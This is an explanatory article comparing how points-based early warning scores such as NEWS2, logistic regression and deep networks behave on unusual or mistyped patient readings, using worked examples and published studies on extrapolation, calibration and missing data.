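# Do simpler clinical prediction models fail more gracefully on unusual physiology?

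## The question and the terms it needs

Clinical prediction models are formulas that use data hospitals already record, such as pulse, temperature, blood tests and age, to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition, or to die. Hospitals use them to watch for deterioration on the wards and for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the immune response damages the patient's own organs. The models range from point scores that a nurse can add up on paper to deep neural networks with too many calculations to follow by hand. A common argument is that simpler models are safer because they fail more gracefully when a patient is unlike those used to develop them.

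In an invented but plausible case, paramedics bring in a woman of 70 whom a neighbour found in an unheated flat. Her temperature is 33.0°C, her pulse is 38 beats a minute and she is breathing 11 times a minute. Her systolic blood pressure is 112 mmHg, her blood oxygen saturation is 96% on room air, and she is alert. Few patients on an ordinary ward have readings like these. What risk would each kind of model predict for her?

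### Three kinds of model

A points-based score gives each measurement a few points according to the range it falls in, and adds them up. The main example here is NEWS2, the second version of the UK's National Early Warning Score, whose full rule fits in a small table. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) published it for patients aged 16 and over.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
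|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 2 (%) | 88–92, or higher without extra oxygen | 86–87, or 93–94 with extra oxygen | 84–85, or 95–96 with extra oxygen | ≤83, or ≥97 with extra oxygen |
| Extra oxygen | None | | Any | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 |
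| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 |

Staff use scale 2 only for patients with a particular kind of chronic respiratory failure. The woman from the cold flat gets 3 points for temperature, 3 for pulse and 1 for breathing, a total of 7 out of a possible 20. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review and 7 or more for an emergency one, so she is in the top band. A score of 3 on any one measurement also calls for an urgent review by a ward doctor, whatever the total. The total is not a probability, but it can be matched to observed death rates. The Royal College of Physicians reproduces figures for 2,003 patients with sepsis, in which 13.3% of those who arrived with a score of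 7 or 8 died within 30 days, compared with 5.5% of those who scored 4 or less.

Much of this behaviour comes from human judgement rather than data. The developers checked the score against a large hospital database, but they also adjusted the weights based on clinical opinion and decided that a very slow pulse should count as a warning, as a very fast one does.

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. In symbols, ln(p/(1−p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where p is the risk, the x's are the readings and the b's are numbers that a computer fits to past patients. Suppose a developer fits a model to ward patients, and most of those who deteriorated had fevers and fast pulses. The made-up weights are 0.03 for each heartbeat per minute, 0.4 for each degree Celsius and 0.1 for each breath per minute. Suppose also that a patient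 with a pulse of 80, a temperature of 37°C and 16 breaths a minute has a sum of −2.94, which is a 5% risk. Compared with that patient, the woman's slower pulse lowers the sum by 1.26, her lower temperature by 1.6 and her slower breathing by 0.5. Her sum is −6.30, which gives an estimated risk of 0.18%, or about one in 550.

So two simple models produce opposite results for the same patient. A developer could fix the regression by splitting pulse and temperature into ranges, as NEWS2 does, or by fitting curves to them, but either change would make the model slightly less simple.

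A deep network passes the inputs through several layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to them, so the effect of one reading can depend on all the others. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, process a series of readings in time order and can therefore pick up a trend. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) tested an LSTM alongside two convolutional networks, which run small filters along the record. The output of such a network for the woman would depend on the handful of cold, slow-pulsed patients in its training data, if there were any, and on how the fitted network extrapolates beyond them, because its structure alone doesn't determine the result. Her estimate might be high, or it might be close to that of a healthy sleeper,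 whose pulse and breathing are also slow.

### Unfamiliar populations and unfamiliar patients

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or records on which developers built a model and those on which a hospital uses it. It is common and often large. Tranchellini and colleagues compared three collections of intensive care records, two American and one Swiss, on 48 measurements that change over a stay. Between any two collections, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. Shift occurs because hospitals admit different patients, follow different protocols and label their data differently.

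Time has a similar effect within one hospital. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a scenario of 100 consecutive intensive care patients, 11 of them with sepsis, and an alert threshold of 10% risk. A model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more case of sepsis and raise seven more false alarms in 2017 to 2019 than in 2008 to 2010.

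Both of these findings concern the average patient. The woman from the cold flat is an out-of-distribution patient, meaning that her readings, or their combination, were rare or absent in the training data. She could turn up at the hospital that built the model, in the year it was built, with no shift in the population. A hospital with older and sicker patients than the training hospital does have a shifted population, but the training data may have included patients like all of them, only in different proportions. Evidence about how a model performs on a shifted population is therefore weak evidence about how it performs on out-of-distribution patients, and vice versa. Most published evaluations address shifted populations.

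### Ranking, calibration and confident error

Those evaluations mostly measure two properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can do well on one property and badly on the other.

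Suppose a model estimates ten patients' risks of death at 60%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%, and the patients at 60% and 30% die. The estimates add up to two expected deaths, matching the number that occurred. There are 16 ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and the model ranks 15 of the pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94. Dividing every estimate by 100 keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.94, but the estimates now add up to only 0.02 expected deaths. If the alert threshold is 10% or higher, the original model flags both patients who die and five who live, while the rescaled model flags nobody.

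Something similar but less drastic happened in practice with EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average estimate was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the estimate had risen to 7.6% while mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so anyone who checked only how well the model ranked patients by risk would have missed the growing overestimate.

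A confident error is a wrong prediction that lies close to 0 or 1 or, for a score, far from the alert threshold. The made-up regression's estimate of 0.18% is a confident error if the woman from the cold flat dies. A single case proves little, because about one in every hundred patients with a perfectly calibrated estimate of 1% will die. An excess of such errors among patients of a certain kind suggests a problem, and it can occur even when the model's overall calibration looks fine. Suppose a model correctly estimates the risk of 990 ordinary patients, which averages 10%, but gives ten unusual patients a risk of 1% when half of them die. The model predicts about 99 deaths, and 104 occur. Few auditors would worry about a 5% gap, but the model underestimates the unusual patients' risk by a factor of 50.

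### What counts as graceful failure

"Graceful" can mean several things, and people do not always say which they mean. Breaking the term into measurable parts is more useful.

The size of the error is the difference between the estimated risk and how often the outcome actually occurs in patients of that kind. For a points-based score, which gives no probability, the nearest equivalent is how far the total falls on the wrong side of the alert threshold. In NEWS2, no single measurement can add more than 3 points, however extreme or badly mistyped, which limits the error that one reading can cause.

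Smoothness is how gradually a model's error grows as patients become more unusual. If estimates worsen a little with each degree of body temperature, users have some warning of where the model stops being reliable. They have no such warning if it works down to 35°C and then fails abruptly. Simple models are not always smooth. On NEWS2, a pulse of 41 earns 1 point and a pulse of 40 earns 3, so a drop of one beat per minute can raise a patient's total from 5 to 7 and change the response from urgent to emergency. The invented regression is perfectly smooth, but its estimates still gradually become wrong.

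The remaining part is whether anyone notices the error before the patient comes to harm. A nurse might see that the number makes no sense, an engineer might spot the problem when reading the weights before installation, or a separate check might withhold the prediction. A model that does badly on size and smoothness can still be tolerable if people reliably catch its errors. Finding out whether they do requires experiments on people.

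### Limiting errors or exposing them

The common argument for simple models contains two rival claims. One is that simplicity limits confident errors, because a model with few parts cannot go very far wrong on an unusual patient. The other is that simplicity only exposes such errors, which are just as frequent and as large but easier to spot. If the first is right, a hospital gains safety by installing a simple model even if nobody ever inspects it, whereas under the second the gain depends on someone having the time and knowledge to look. A separate claim is that the choice of inputs, training data and bounds matters more than the form of the model. The case of the cold flat gives this some support, because a decision about how to score a slow pulse and a low temperature separated the sensible answer from the absurd one.

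Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, makes the statistical case for simple models, arguing that added complexity brings diminishing returns. On ten randomly chosen data sets, he compared the best result he could find in the literature with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that relies on weighted sums much as logistic regression does. The older method achieved at least 85% of the available improvement over simply guessing the most common class, and more than 90% in seven of the ten data sets. Hand argues that sophisticated methods gain their extra accuracy from fine details of the training data, which are the least likely to persist when the population changes. These small gains may then be "swamped" by uncertainties that the comparison ignored. He expects the same when a diagnostic rule moves between hospitals or clinics, because who seeks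 treatment and who gets it differ from place to place.

Hand's evidence on change over time comes from bank loans. He fitted a linear model and a classification tree, which sorts cases by a series of branching splits, to 2,500 early customers of a British bank and followed both models up to the 60,000th customer. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. That was about when the bank could first have used the tree, because it takes two years to learn whether a borrower repays a two-year loan. This is good evidence that an advantage measured in the laboratory can disappear, but not that the simple model ends up making fewer extreme mistakes. Because the result is an average over thousands of borrowers, it also provides little information about any one unusual case.

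Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, a reply published alongside Hand's paper, disputed the inference. A classifier gets a case right as long as it ranks the correct class first, so two methods can have similar error rates while one estimates the probabilities far better. Many applications depend on those probabilities, as in a hospital that acts at 10% risk. Friedman also pointed out that in Hand's own table the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method in more than half of the data sets, and nearly six times as many in one. As for changing populations, modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and a developer who expects change can choose a looser fit. Friedman saw no reason to assume in advance that an older method's particular coarseness would be the right amount. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, conceded that last point but maintained,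 more narrowly, that "simple is better" when a developer does not know in what way a problem departs from the textbook.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models on grounds of accountability. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. For structured data with meaningful variables, she finds, deep networks often do no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules. One reason to expect this, she argues, is that a finite data set usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes one that a person can read. In her main example, from criminal justice, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary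 tool widely used in American courts. She discusses medicine more briefly, noting that physicians have developed hundreds of point scores and describing an algorithm that finds good integer points by optimisation, where a developer might otherwise round regression weights. She suggests a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

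Rudin warns that if a database does not cover every situation that can arise, a model may be making predictions for cases very different from anything in its training. That is also true of a regression. Her medical example is a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, a sign of which machine took the picture. She argues that an interpretable model would have revealed this. Most of her case therefore supports the view that simplicity exposes errors. She comes closest to arguing that simplicity limits errors when she discusses data entry for COMPAS. With more than 130 factors to fill in and a 1% rate of typing mistakes, over half of all forms will contain at least one mistake, and a model with five inputs offers fewer chances to make one.

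The opposing argument is that a simple model may be wrong about unusual patients because it is simple. Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, reviewed 24 studies and explain that scores like NEWS2 leave out trends and interactions. The total is the same whether the patient is improving or getting worse, and each reading is scored separately, although the meaning of a pulse or breathing rate can depend on temperature. Cold slows the heart, for example, so a doctor would consider the temperature of the woman from the cold flat, 33°C, when interpreting her pulse of 38, whereas NEWS2 adds 3 points for each separately. In the studies that compared the two approaches, the machine learning models were generally more accurate. However, 23 of the 24 studies used existing records, and the review counts logistic regression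 as machine learning, so it supports deep networks less strongly than it may appear to.

Patients are often unusual because of a combination of readings. A model that only adds up the effect of each reading can't represent how the readings interact. A neural network can, but it has to learn the interaction from examples, and unusual combinations have the fewest examples. We can't tell from the form of the models which limitation is worse.

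Friedman wrote that good, representative training data generally matter more than the choice of classifier. Hand, who disagreed with him about much else, endorsed the remark "entirely" and suggested that the best way to improve a model dramatically is often to give it additional, well-chosen variables. Inputs can also do harm. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical risk for sepsis models that use laboratory results. Depending on how such a model handles missing data, it may return a low risk merely because nobody has ordered the tests, and a reassured doctor may then put off ordering them. This could happen as easily with a regression with a dozen weights as with a deep network.

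## How each kind of model treats values it has never seen

If a nurse types 160 breaths a minute instead of 16, the model receives a value that no patient in its training data had. The same may happen when too much morphine slows a patient's breathing to 4 breaths a minute. Such readings are too rare for hospital records to show how well a model handles them, but what it will return can often be worked out from its arithmetic.

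### Logistic regression follows its line

Suppose a logistic regression has respiratory rate as its only input and, with invented weights, calculates the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), as −3 + 0.1 × (respiratory rate − 16). The estimated risk, p, is about 4.7% at 16 breaths a minute and 35% at 40, which is plausible for someone breathing that fast. At the mistyped 160 it is over 99.99%, because each extra breath a minute multiplies the odds by about 1.1, however high the rate already is. The estimate falls to 1.5% at 4 breaths a minute and to 1.0%, the lowest this formula can produce, for someone who has stopped breathing.

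With more inputs, the predicted probability also approaches 0 or 1 as the readings move further from the average in almost any direction. If x is the patient's readings, w the weights and b the constant, the log-odds are w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each reading times its weight. Developers often express each reading as a distance from the average patient, so multiplying x by a growing number α moves the patient further from the average while keeping the pattern of readings the same. The log-odds become α(w·x) + b. As α grows, they rise without limit if w·x is positive, so the probability approaches 1, and fall without limit if w·x is negative, so the probability approaches 0. If w·x is exactly zero, the contributions of the different readings cancel out and the probability stays the same.

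The logistic regression formula doesn't account for how many training patients had similar readings, and its estimates become most extreme where there is the least data. This counts against the claim that simplicity limits confident errors, but gives some support to the claim that simplicity makes them easier to find, since anyone with the weights and a calculator can work out the estimate for 4 or 160 breaths per minute before a hospital installs the model.

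### Networks made of straight pieces

Many deep networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their non-linear function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, the term 0.1 × max(0, respiratory rate − 16) is flat up to 16 breaths a minute and then rises in a straight line. A network combines many such terms, so a graph of its log-odds against any one reading is a line with many bends. The number of bends is finite, and the line stays straight beyond the last one.

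*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every set of patient readings x, multiplying x by an ever larger number α pushes a ReLU network's probability for some class k towards 1. That probability is exp(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(αx)), where f_k is the network's raw output for class k. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its outputs are plain weighted sums of the inputs. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it. Increasing α moves the input along a straight path, which must therefore eventually stay in one region. There the network is a logistic regression, or the version of it for several classes, and the earlier argument applies.

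The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit and a piecewise linear output, which ReLU networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers have. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in the outermost regions, because their outputs would then rise together and neither would dominate. Hein and colleagues call this last condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it, unless its output is constant. But a developer can break it on purpose by capping every reading at some value.

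To find out how far away "far" is, they multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident about what the image showed. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, but between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. Training methods that penalise confidence on noise raised most of these factors but did not remove the effect. Even when they cut the scaled images back to the valid range of pixel values, the networks trained without these methods were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them.

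A typing error changes only one reading. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020), written with hospitals in mind, proves that a network also becomes certain when a single input grows. The proof requires that, in the outermost region, every class's output depends on every input and no two classes respond equally to the growing one. In a toy data set with two inputs, about 6.3% of the plotted points broke the first requirement. The proof does not cover yes-or-no inputs, which cannot keep growing. For averages of several networks, the paper shows that common measures of uncertainty settle at a fixed level under similar conditions. Once they settle, 1,600 breaths a minute would produce no more uncertainty than 160.

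A hospital can't tell from this whether a model will confidently predict a high risk or a low one. For a regression, anyone can look up whether the weight on respiratory rate is positive or negative. A network's slope beyond its last bend depends heavily on the few training patients near the edge of the data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) reports that small ReLU networks trained on simple curves typically continued whatever trend the data had at the edge. If the few fastest breathers in a training set happened to survive, a network might return a risk close to zero at 160 breaths per minute.

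### Outputs with a ceiling

NEWS2 gives 3 points for a respiratory rate of 4, 40 or 160 breaths a minute. If the patient's other readings are normal, the total is 3 in all three cases. The original NEWS treated a 3 on any one vital sign as seriously as a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians dropped that rule after an analysis of a large data set found that escalating care whenever one vital sign scored 3 would increase the workload by 40% and detect only 3% more adverse outcomes. The 3-point cap therefore keeps a typing error from summoning the emergency team, but it also weakens the warning for a patient who has almost stopped breathing. The College argues that a serious disturbance of one vital sign rarely occurs alone. A patient who has had too much morphine, for example, would probably also be unresponsive, which adds another 3 points.

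A capped score also can't distinguish a severe reading from an extreme one, or a real reading from a mistyped one. A doctor who sees "160" will recognise the mistake immediately, but can't do so from the 3 points alone.

Decision trees have a similar limit. If a tree's highest split on respiratory rate is at 30, a patient at 160 falls in the same group as one at 31 and gets the same estimate, usually the proportion of that group's training patients who had the outcome. Methods that average or add up many trees also give constant estimates beyond the last split. Tree-based methods have the weakness of grouping rare patients with common ones. If the lowest split is at 12, the patient breathing 4 times a minute joins a group made up mostly of people breathing 10 or 11 times, many of them healthy and asleep, and gets their low risk estimate. If a group has twenty training patients who all survived,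 its estimated risk of death is exactly 0% unless the developer adjusts for the group's small size.

In an LSTM, the last step in computing each hidden value multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by another between −1 and 1, so the result stays between −1 and 1 however large the inputs are. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of these values plus a constant, they can't exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values plus that constant. This limit can still allow near-certainty. With 100 hidden values, weights that average 0.1 in absolute value and a constant of zero, the limit on the log-odds is 10, which corresponds to a probability of 99.995%. To keep the estimate below 90%, the limit would have to be about 2.2.

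The bound also applies only to inputs that pass through the LSTM. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes VC-MAES, a Korean model that predicts deterioration on general wards. It processes hourly vital signs and blood results with an LSTM, processes static information in separate layers, and merges the two later. Age would naturally be part of the static information. If the separate layers use ReLUs, a mistyped age could shift the output without limit, whereas the LSTM would limit the effect of a mistyped pulse.

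Other networks can also have a ceiling. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that a probability can approach 1 only if the gap between the classes' raw outputs grows without limit. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, prevents this by rescaling the values inside the network for each patient, whereas batch normalisation doesn't because it rescales by averages from the training data. Ziomek and colleagues proved that one use of layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide network bounds its average output, and in their small experiments the outputs of networks with layer normalisation levelled off outside the data. However, the bound they derived grows in proportion to the number of training cases, so for a large hospital data set it could be too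 high to be useful in practice.

A model that gives each class an equal probability on unfamiliar inputs may still be unsafe. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which add up bump-shaped functions centred on the training cases. Far from all of these cases, a radial basis function network gives every class about the same probability, or 50% each when there are two. This favours neither class when sorting photographs, but on a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, a 50% risk would set off an alert.

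### Risk that rises in both directions

The regression's estimate of 1.5% at 4 breaths a minute is wrong because a straight line can only go up or down. Many vital signs have U-shaped risk, which rises when a reading is either too low or too high.

For example, Lan, He and Hu (2025), in *Admission heart rate and in-hospital mortality in acute myocardial infarction*, studied 1,510 heart attack patients in intensive care. In hospital, 7.9% of those with a pulse of 60 to 99 died, compared with 13.7% of those below 60 and 17.3% of those at 100 or above. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of death were 1.58 times as high in the slow group as in the middle one, though the size of the extra risk is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.45). When they fitted a single straight line instead, the odds rose by 19% for every 10 beats per minute, which would wrongly imply that a patient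 with a pulse of 50 had about 40% lower odds of death than one with a pulse of 80.

For respiratory rate, the risk at low values is less clear. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal patterns of respiratory rate exposure and mortality in critically ill patients*, analysed the first day of intensive care and found the lowest risk at an average of 16.3 breaths a minute. At an average of 24, the hazard of death was 2.19 times as high, but below 16 it rose only modestly. Slow breathing looked dangerous when they counted the whole stay but not when they counted only the first day, probably because breathing slows as patients die. By contrast, *Ventilatory Parameters and Adjunctive Therapies Associated with ICU Mortality in Severe Pneumonia* reports a J-shaped curve in which low rates may also be harmful. Daily averages can't be used to interpret a single reading of 4, because hardly anyone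 would survive a day at that rate.

Measurement errors in the records are a further problem. In the Swiss data that Xu and colleagues used, 7.8% of respiratory rates were below 5 and 6.7% were zero, mostly because of faults such as a detached sensor. A flexible model trained on these records might learn to give rates near zero little weight, which would be correct on average. Duration helps to separate faults from real slow breathing, since nearly all episodes of very low readings that lasted at least 30 minutes were genuine. A network that processes a series of readings could learn this distinction, but a score or regression that uses only the latest reading cannot.

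Splitting readings into ranges can represent U-shaped risk if the developer assigns points at both ends. NEWS2 gives points for both low and high temperatures because the Royal College of Physicians considered a low temperature in severe sepsis just as worrying as a high one. Some other scores give points at only one end. *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals* describes qSOFA, a three-item score for patients with suspected infection that gives a point for 22 or more breaths a minute and none for slow breathing. In a regression, a developer can fit a separate weight for each range, but few patients fall into the outermost ranges, so those weights are the least reliable.

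The alternative is a spline, a curve made of segments that meet at chosen points called knots. In the simplest spline, the segments are straight. The invented regression needs only one knot, at 16, and a second slope, which gives log-odds of −3 + 0.1 × max(0, rate − 16) + 0.15 × max(0, 16 − rate). This formula still fits on one line, but it is also a very small ReLU network, so the distinction between the simple model and the complex one is less sharp than it looks.

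| Breaths per minute | 4 | 16 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.5% | 4.7% | 35% | Over 99.99% |
| Two slopes | 23% | 4.7% | 35% | Over 99.99% |
| Two slopes, readings limited to 5–40 | 21% | 4.7% | 35% | 35% |
| NEWS2 points | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| qSOFA points | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second slope corrects the estimate for a breathing rate of 4 but not for 160, which is a typing error. Limiting the readings corrects the estimate for 160 in the sense that the model then handles it like a very fast breathing rate.

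Developers often prefer smooth cubic splines. According to *Non-linear relationships in clinical research*, these behave erratically before the first knot and after the last, so statisticians commonly make them linear there. *Predicting Early Mortality in Adult Trauma Patients* uses splines with these straight ends for blood pressure and pulse in a logistic regression for Indian hospitals, with a standard coma scale as the only other input. This simple model extrapolates beyond the outer knots just as a plain regression does.

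Those outer segments can slope in surprising directions. In *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis*, Blythe, Parsons and colleagues (2024) used records of 150,342 admissions to five Australian hospitals to fit a regression for the time to death. Their tests favoured a curve over a straight line for every continuous input. They warned readers not to conclude from the fitted curve that a systolic pressure of 200 or more is protective. That is sound advice about causes, but a hospital using the model would still get a lower estimate of risk for such a patient. Blythe and colleagues left out interactions between readings to keep the sample size adequate, so the model had no separate term for a combination such as a slow pulse in a cold patient.

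### When a reading is missing

According to a review of the literature on the accuracy, strengths, and limitations of ways to measure breathing, respiratory rate is the vital sign most often missing from hospital records. But in the data Blythe and colleagues used, it was missing from 11.5% of observations, compared with 20.3% for pulse and 28.3% for temperature.

A common remedy for a missing value is to fill in a normal one. On a points-based score this happens almost by default, because a blank adds no points. Suppose a patient is breathing 40 times a minute and nobody has recorded it. If 16 is filled in, the invented regression's estimate drops from 35% to 4.7%, and the NEWS2 points for breathing drop from 3 to 0. If everything else is normal, the Royal College of Physicians recommends observations at least every hour, until a review, for a patient with 3 points, and at least every 12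 hours for a patient with none. No ceiling or theorem about distant inputs is relevant here, because the model's input is 16, which is in the middle of the training data, instead of 40.

Very sick patients can have missing readings. *Prehospital Early Warning Scores to Predict Mortality in Patients Using Ambulances*, which also counted missing measurements as normal, notes that crews may skip measurements because they are busy resuscitating a patient or because the measurements have no clinical relevance.

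A missing blood test result is often a good sign. Sim and colleagues, several of whom work for AITRICS, the company behind VC-MAES, tested the model on 6,039 hospital stays. If a patient has no earlier result, VC-MAES fills in a normal one. Over 80% of patients who did not deteriorate had no lactate or blood pH result, compared with about 7% of those who did, presumably because doctors order these tests when they are worried. The AUROC was 0.918 with normal values, 0.883 with random values close to the group's average, and 0.827 with a method that estimates each missing result from the patient's other data. Some of the drop may be because the last two methods differ from the one the developers used to train the model.

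Filling in normal values for missing measurements works in this setting because doctors usually suspect the right patients. It fails when nobody has recognised the illness, which is more likely when the presentation is unusual. It also fails when staff never record an input. The wards in the study did not assess mental state, so Sim and colleagues entered every patient as fully alert. An unresponsive patient's NEWS score would have been 3 points too low, and nobody would have noticed the error.

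A safer approach is to give the model an input that marks a reading as missing. In a separate experiment, Sim and colleagues added a yes-or-no input for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the test results, and the AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.849. A logistic regression can include the same input with one extra weight.

### Living patients and corrupted records

For vital signs, the results about ever larger inputs apply mostly to corrupted data. The invented regression doesn't reach 99% until about 92 breaths a minute, far above what staff normally see in adults. Xu and colleagues treated readings above 40 as mostly artefact, and only 0.40% of the records in their main American database were that high. Body temperature can rise even less, since 42°C is only 14% above normal. But if a healthy 98.6°F is entered as Celsius, a weight of 0.4 per degree adds almost 25 to the log-odds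 and makes the patient's death or deterioration look certain, while NEWS2 adds 2 points.

Hospitals can catch such mistakes by checking readings before the model receives them, but the estimate then depends on how the software corrects the reading. Without a check, the invented regression returns over 99.99% for 160 breaths a minute. It returns 35% if the software lowers the reading to 40, and 4.7% if the software deletes it and fills in 16. Range checks and all the models discussed here miss errors that produce a plausible value, such as 16 typed for 36.

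Extreme values are usually mistakes, except in blood tests. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is normally below about 5 mg/L and can exceed 300 in a severe infection. A straight line fitted mainly to patients with mild illness may then produce a near-certain prediction for a patient whose extreme result is real. Taking the logarithm of the result first reduces the problem because it turns a sixtyfold increase into a moderate one.

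A straight line's failure to fit U-shaped risk and the effects of filling in missing values can both occur in living patients without any extreme readings. The earlier invented regression gave the woman from the cold flat an estimate of 0.18% because three survivable readings all pushed the estimate in the same direction. Each reading would have passed a range check. We can't predict from the theorems what a deep network would return for her, so we would have to run the trained network on her readings.

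## Tests on constructed patients with extreme vital signs

Hospital records contain few patients like the woman from the cold flat, but researchers can construct some by replacing the pulse or temperature in a real patient's record with an extreme value. They then run a trained model on the altered record. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) did this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They trained models to predict death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care, then tested them on 177,507 constructed patients.

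The training records came from two American collections. MIMIC-III has 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, 13.2% of which ended in death, and eICU has 30,681 stays at many hospitals, 11.5% of which ended in death. The main comparison was between three models trained on MIMIC-III. The logistic regression could not process a series of readings, so the researchers condensed each record into 714 numbers: six summaries, such as the mean and the minimum, of 17 measurements over seven parts of the stay. The LSTM had 7,569 parameters. A larger "channel-wise" LSTM, which processed each measurement separately before combining them, had 153,025. An estimated risk above 22% counted as an alert.

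The researchers built all but 12 of the constructed patients from the data of five survivors whose readings looked healthy. They replaced one or more vital signs for the whole 48 hours and left everything else unchanged. They changed six at once in 126,950 cases (both blood pressures, blood glucose, breathing rate, pulse and temperature), two in 42,500, one in 7,075, and the coma score in 970. They labelled a patient as a death if the new readings stayed in a dangerous range, and a model passed if it raised an alert for that patient.

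### Falling coma scores

Logistic regression did best on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up points for opening the eyes (1 to 4), speaking (1 to 5) and moving (1 to 6). A total of 3 to 8 means a severe injury. The regression estimated a risk of at least 30% for every severe injury and a low risk for every mild one, and its estimates changed smoothly for scores in between.

Both LSTMs were erratic. The channel-wise LSTM gave a near-zero risk to 15 severe injuries. It gave a 1% risk to a patient who could not move at all and had a total of 10, but a 58% risk to an otherwise identical patient who could move a little and had a total of 12. The other LSTM predicted a much higher chance of survival for a patient with a total of 7 than for one with a total of 9.

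This is the study's best evidence that simplicity can limit confident errors. Risk changes in only one direction along the coma scale, so a fixed weight suits it and keeps the regression's predictions from reversing direction at scores that were rare in training. The two networks had no such constraint, and their predictions did reverse at those scores.

The study's most quoted number is in its abstract, which reports that the models "fail to recognize 66% of the injuries". Pias's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies*, reproduces an appendix table in which the two LSTMs each get 33.33% of the coma cases right and logistic regression gets 100%. The 66% therefore seems to describe only the networks. The table doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models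 fail to detect key health deteriorations*, presents the 66% as the share of critical injuries that hospitals would miss if they relied on today's models, although the injuries in the test were constructed.

The researchers used all 120 combinations of the three Glasgow Coma Scale subscores, so some of the constructed patients could hardly exist, such as one who converses normally but does not open their eyes or move in response to pain. A network's strange estimate matters less for such a patient than for one in an ordinary deep coma.

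### One abnormal vital sign

When only one vital sign was abnormal, logistic regression, the LSTM and the channel-wise LSTM got 37.7%, 37.8% and 22.4% of the cases right, respectively. Even these figures seem to overstate how well the models detect danger, because the test sets apparently include normal readings, which a model gets right by not raising an alert. For example, the breathing rates run from 0 to 100 a minute, and 13 of those 101 values lie outside the study's two danger zones. A model that never raised an alert would score about 13% on this test, and the channel-wise LSTM scored 13.0%.

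The same calculation works for the other vital signs. The "no alerts" column below is calculated from the danger zones in the appendix, and the other columns are the published results.

| Altered vital sign | No alerts at all | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 12.9% | 59.0% | 64.7% | 13.0% |
| Temperature | 23.1% | 46.2% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
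| Oxygen saturation | 10.9% | 38.6% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
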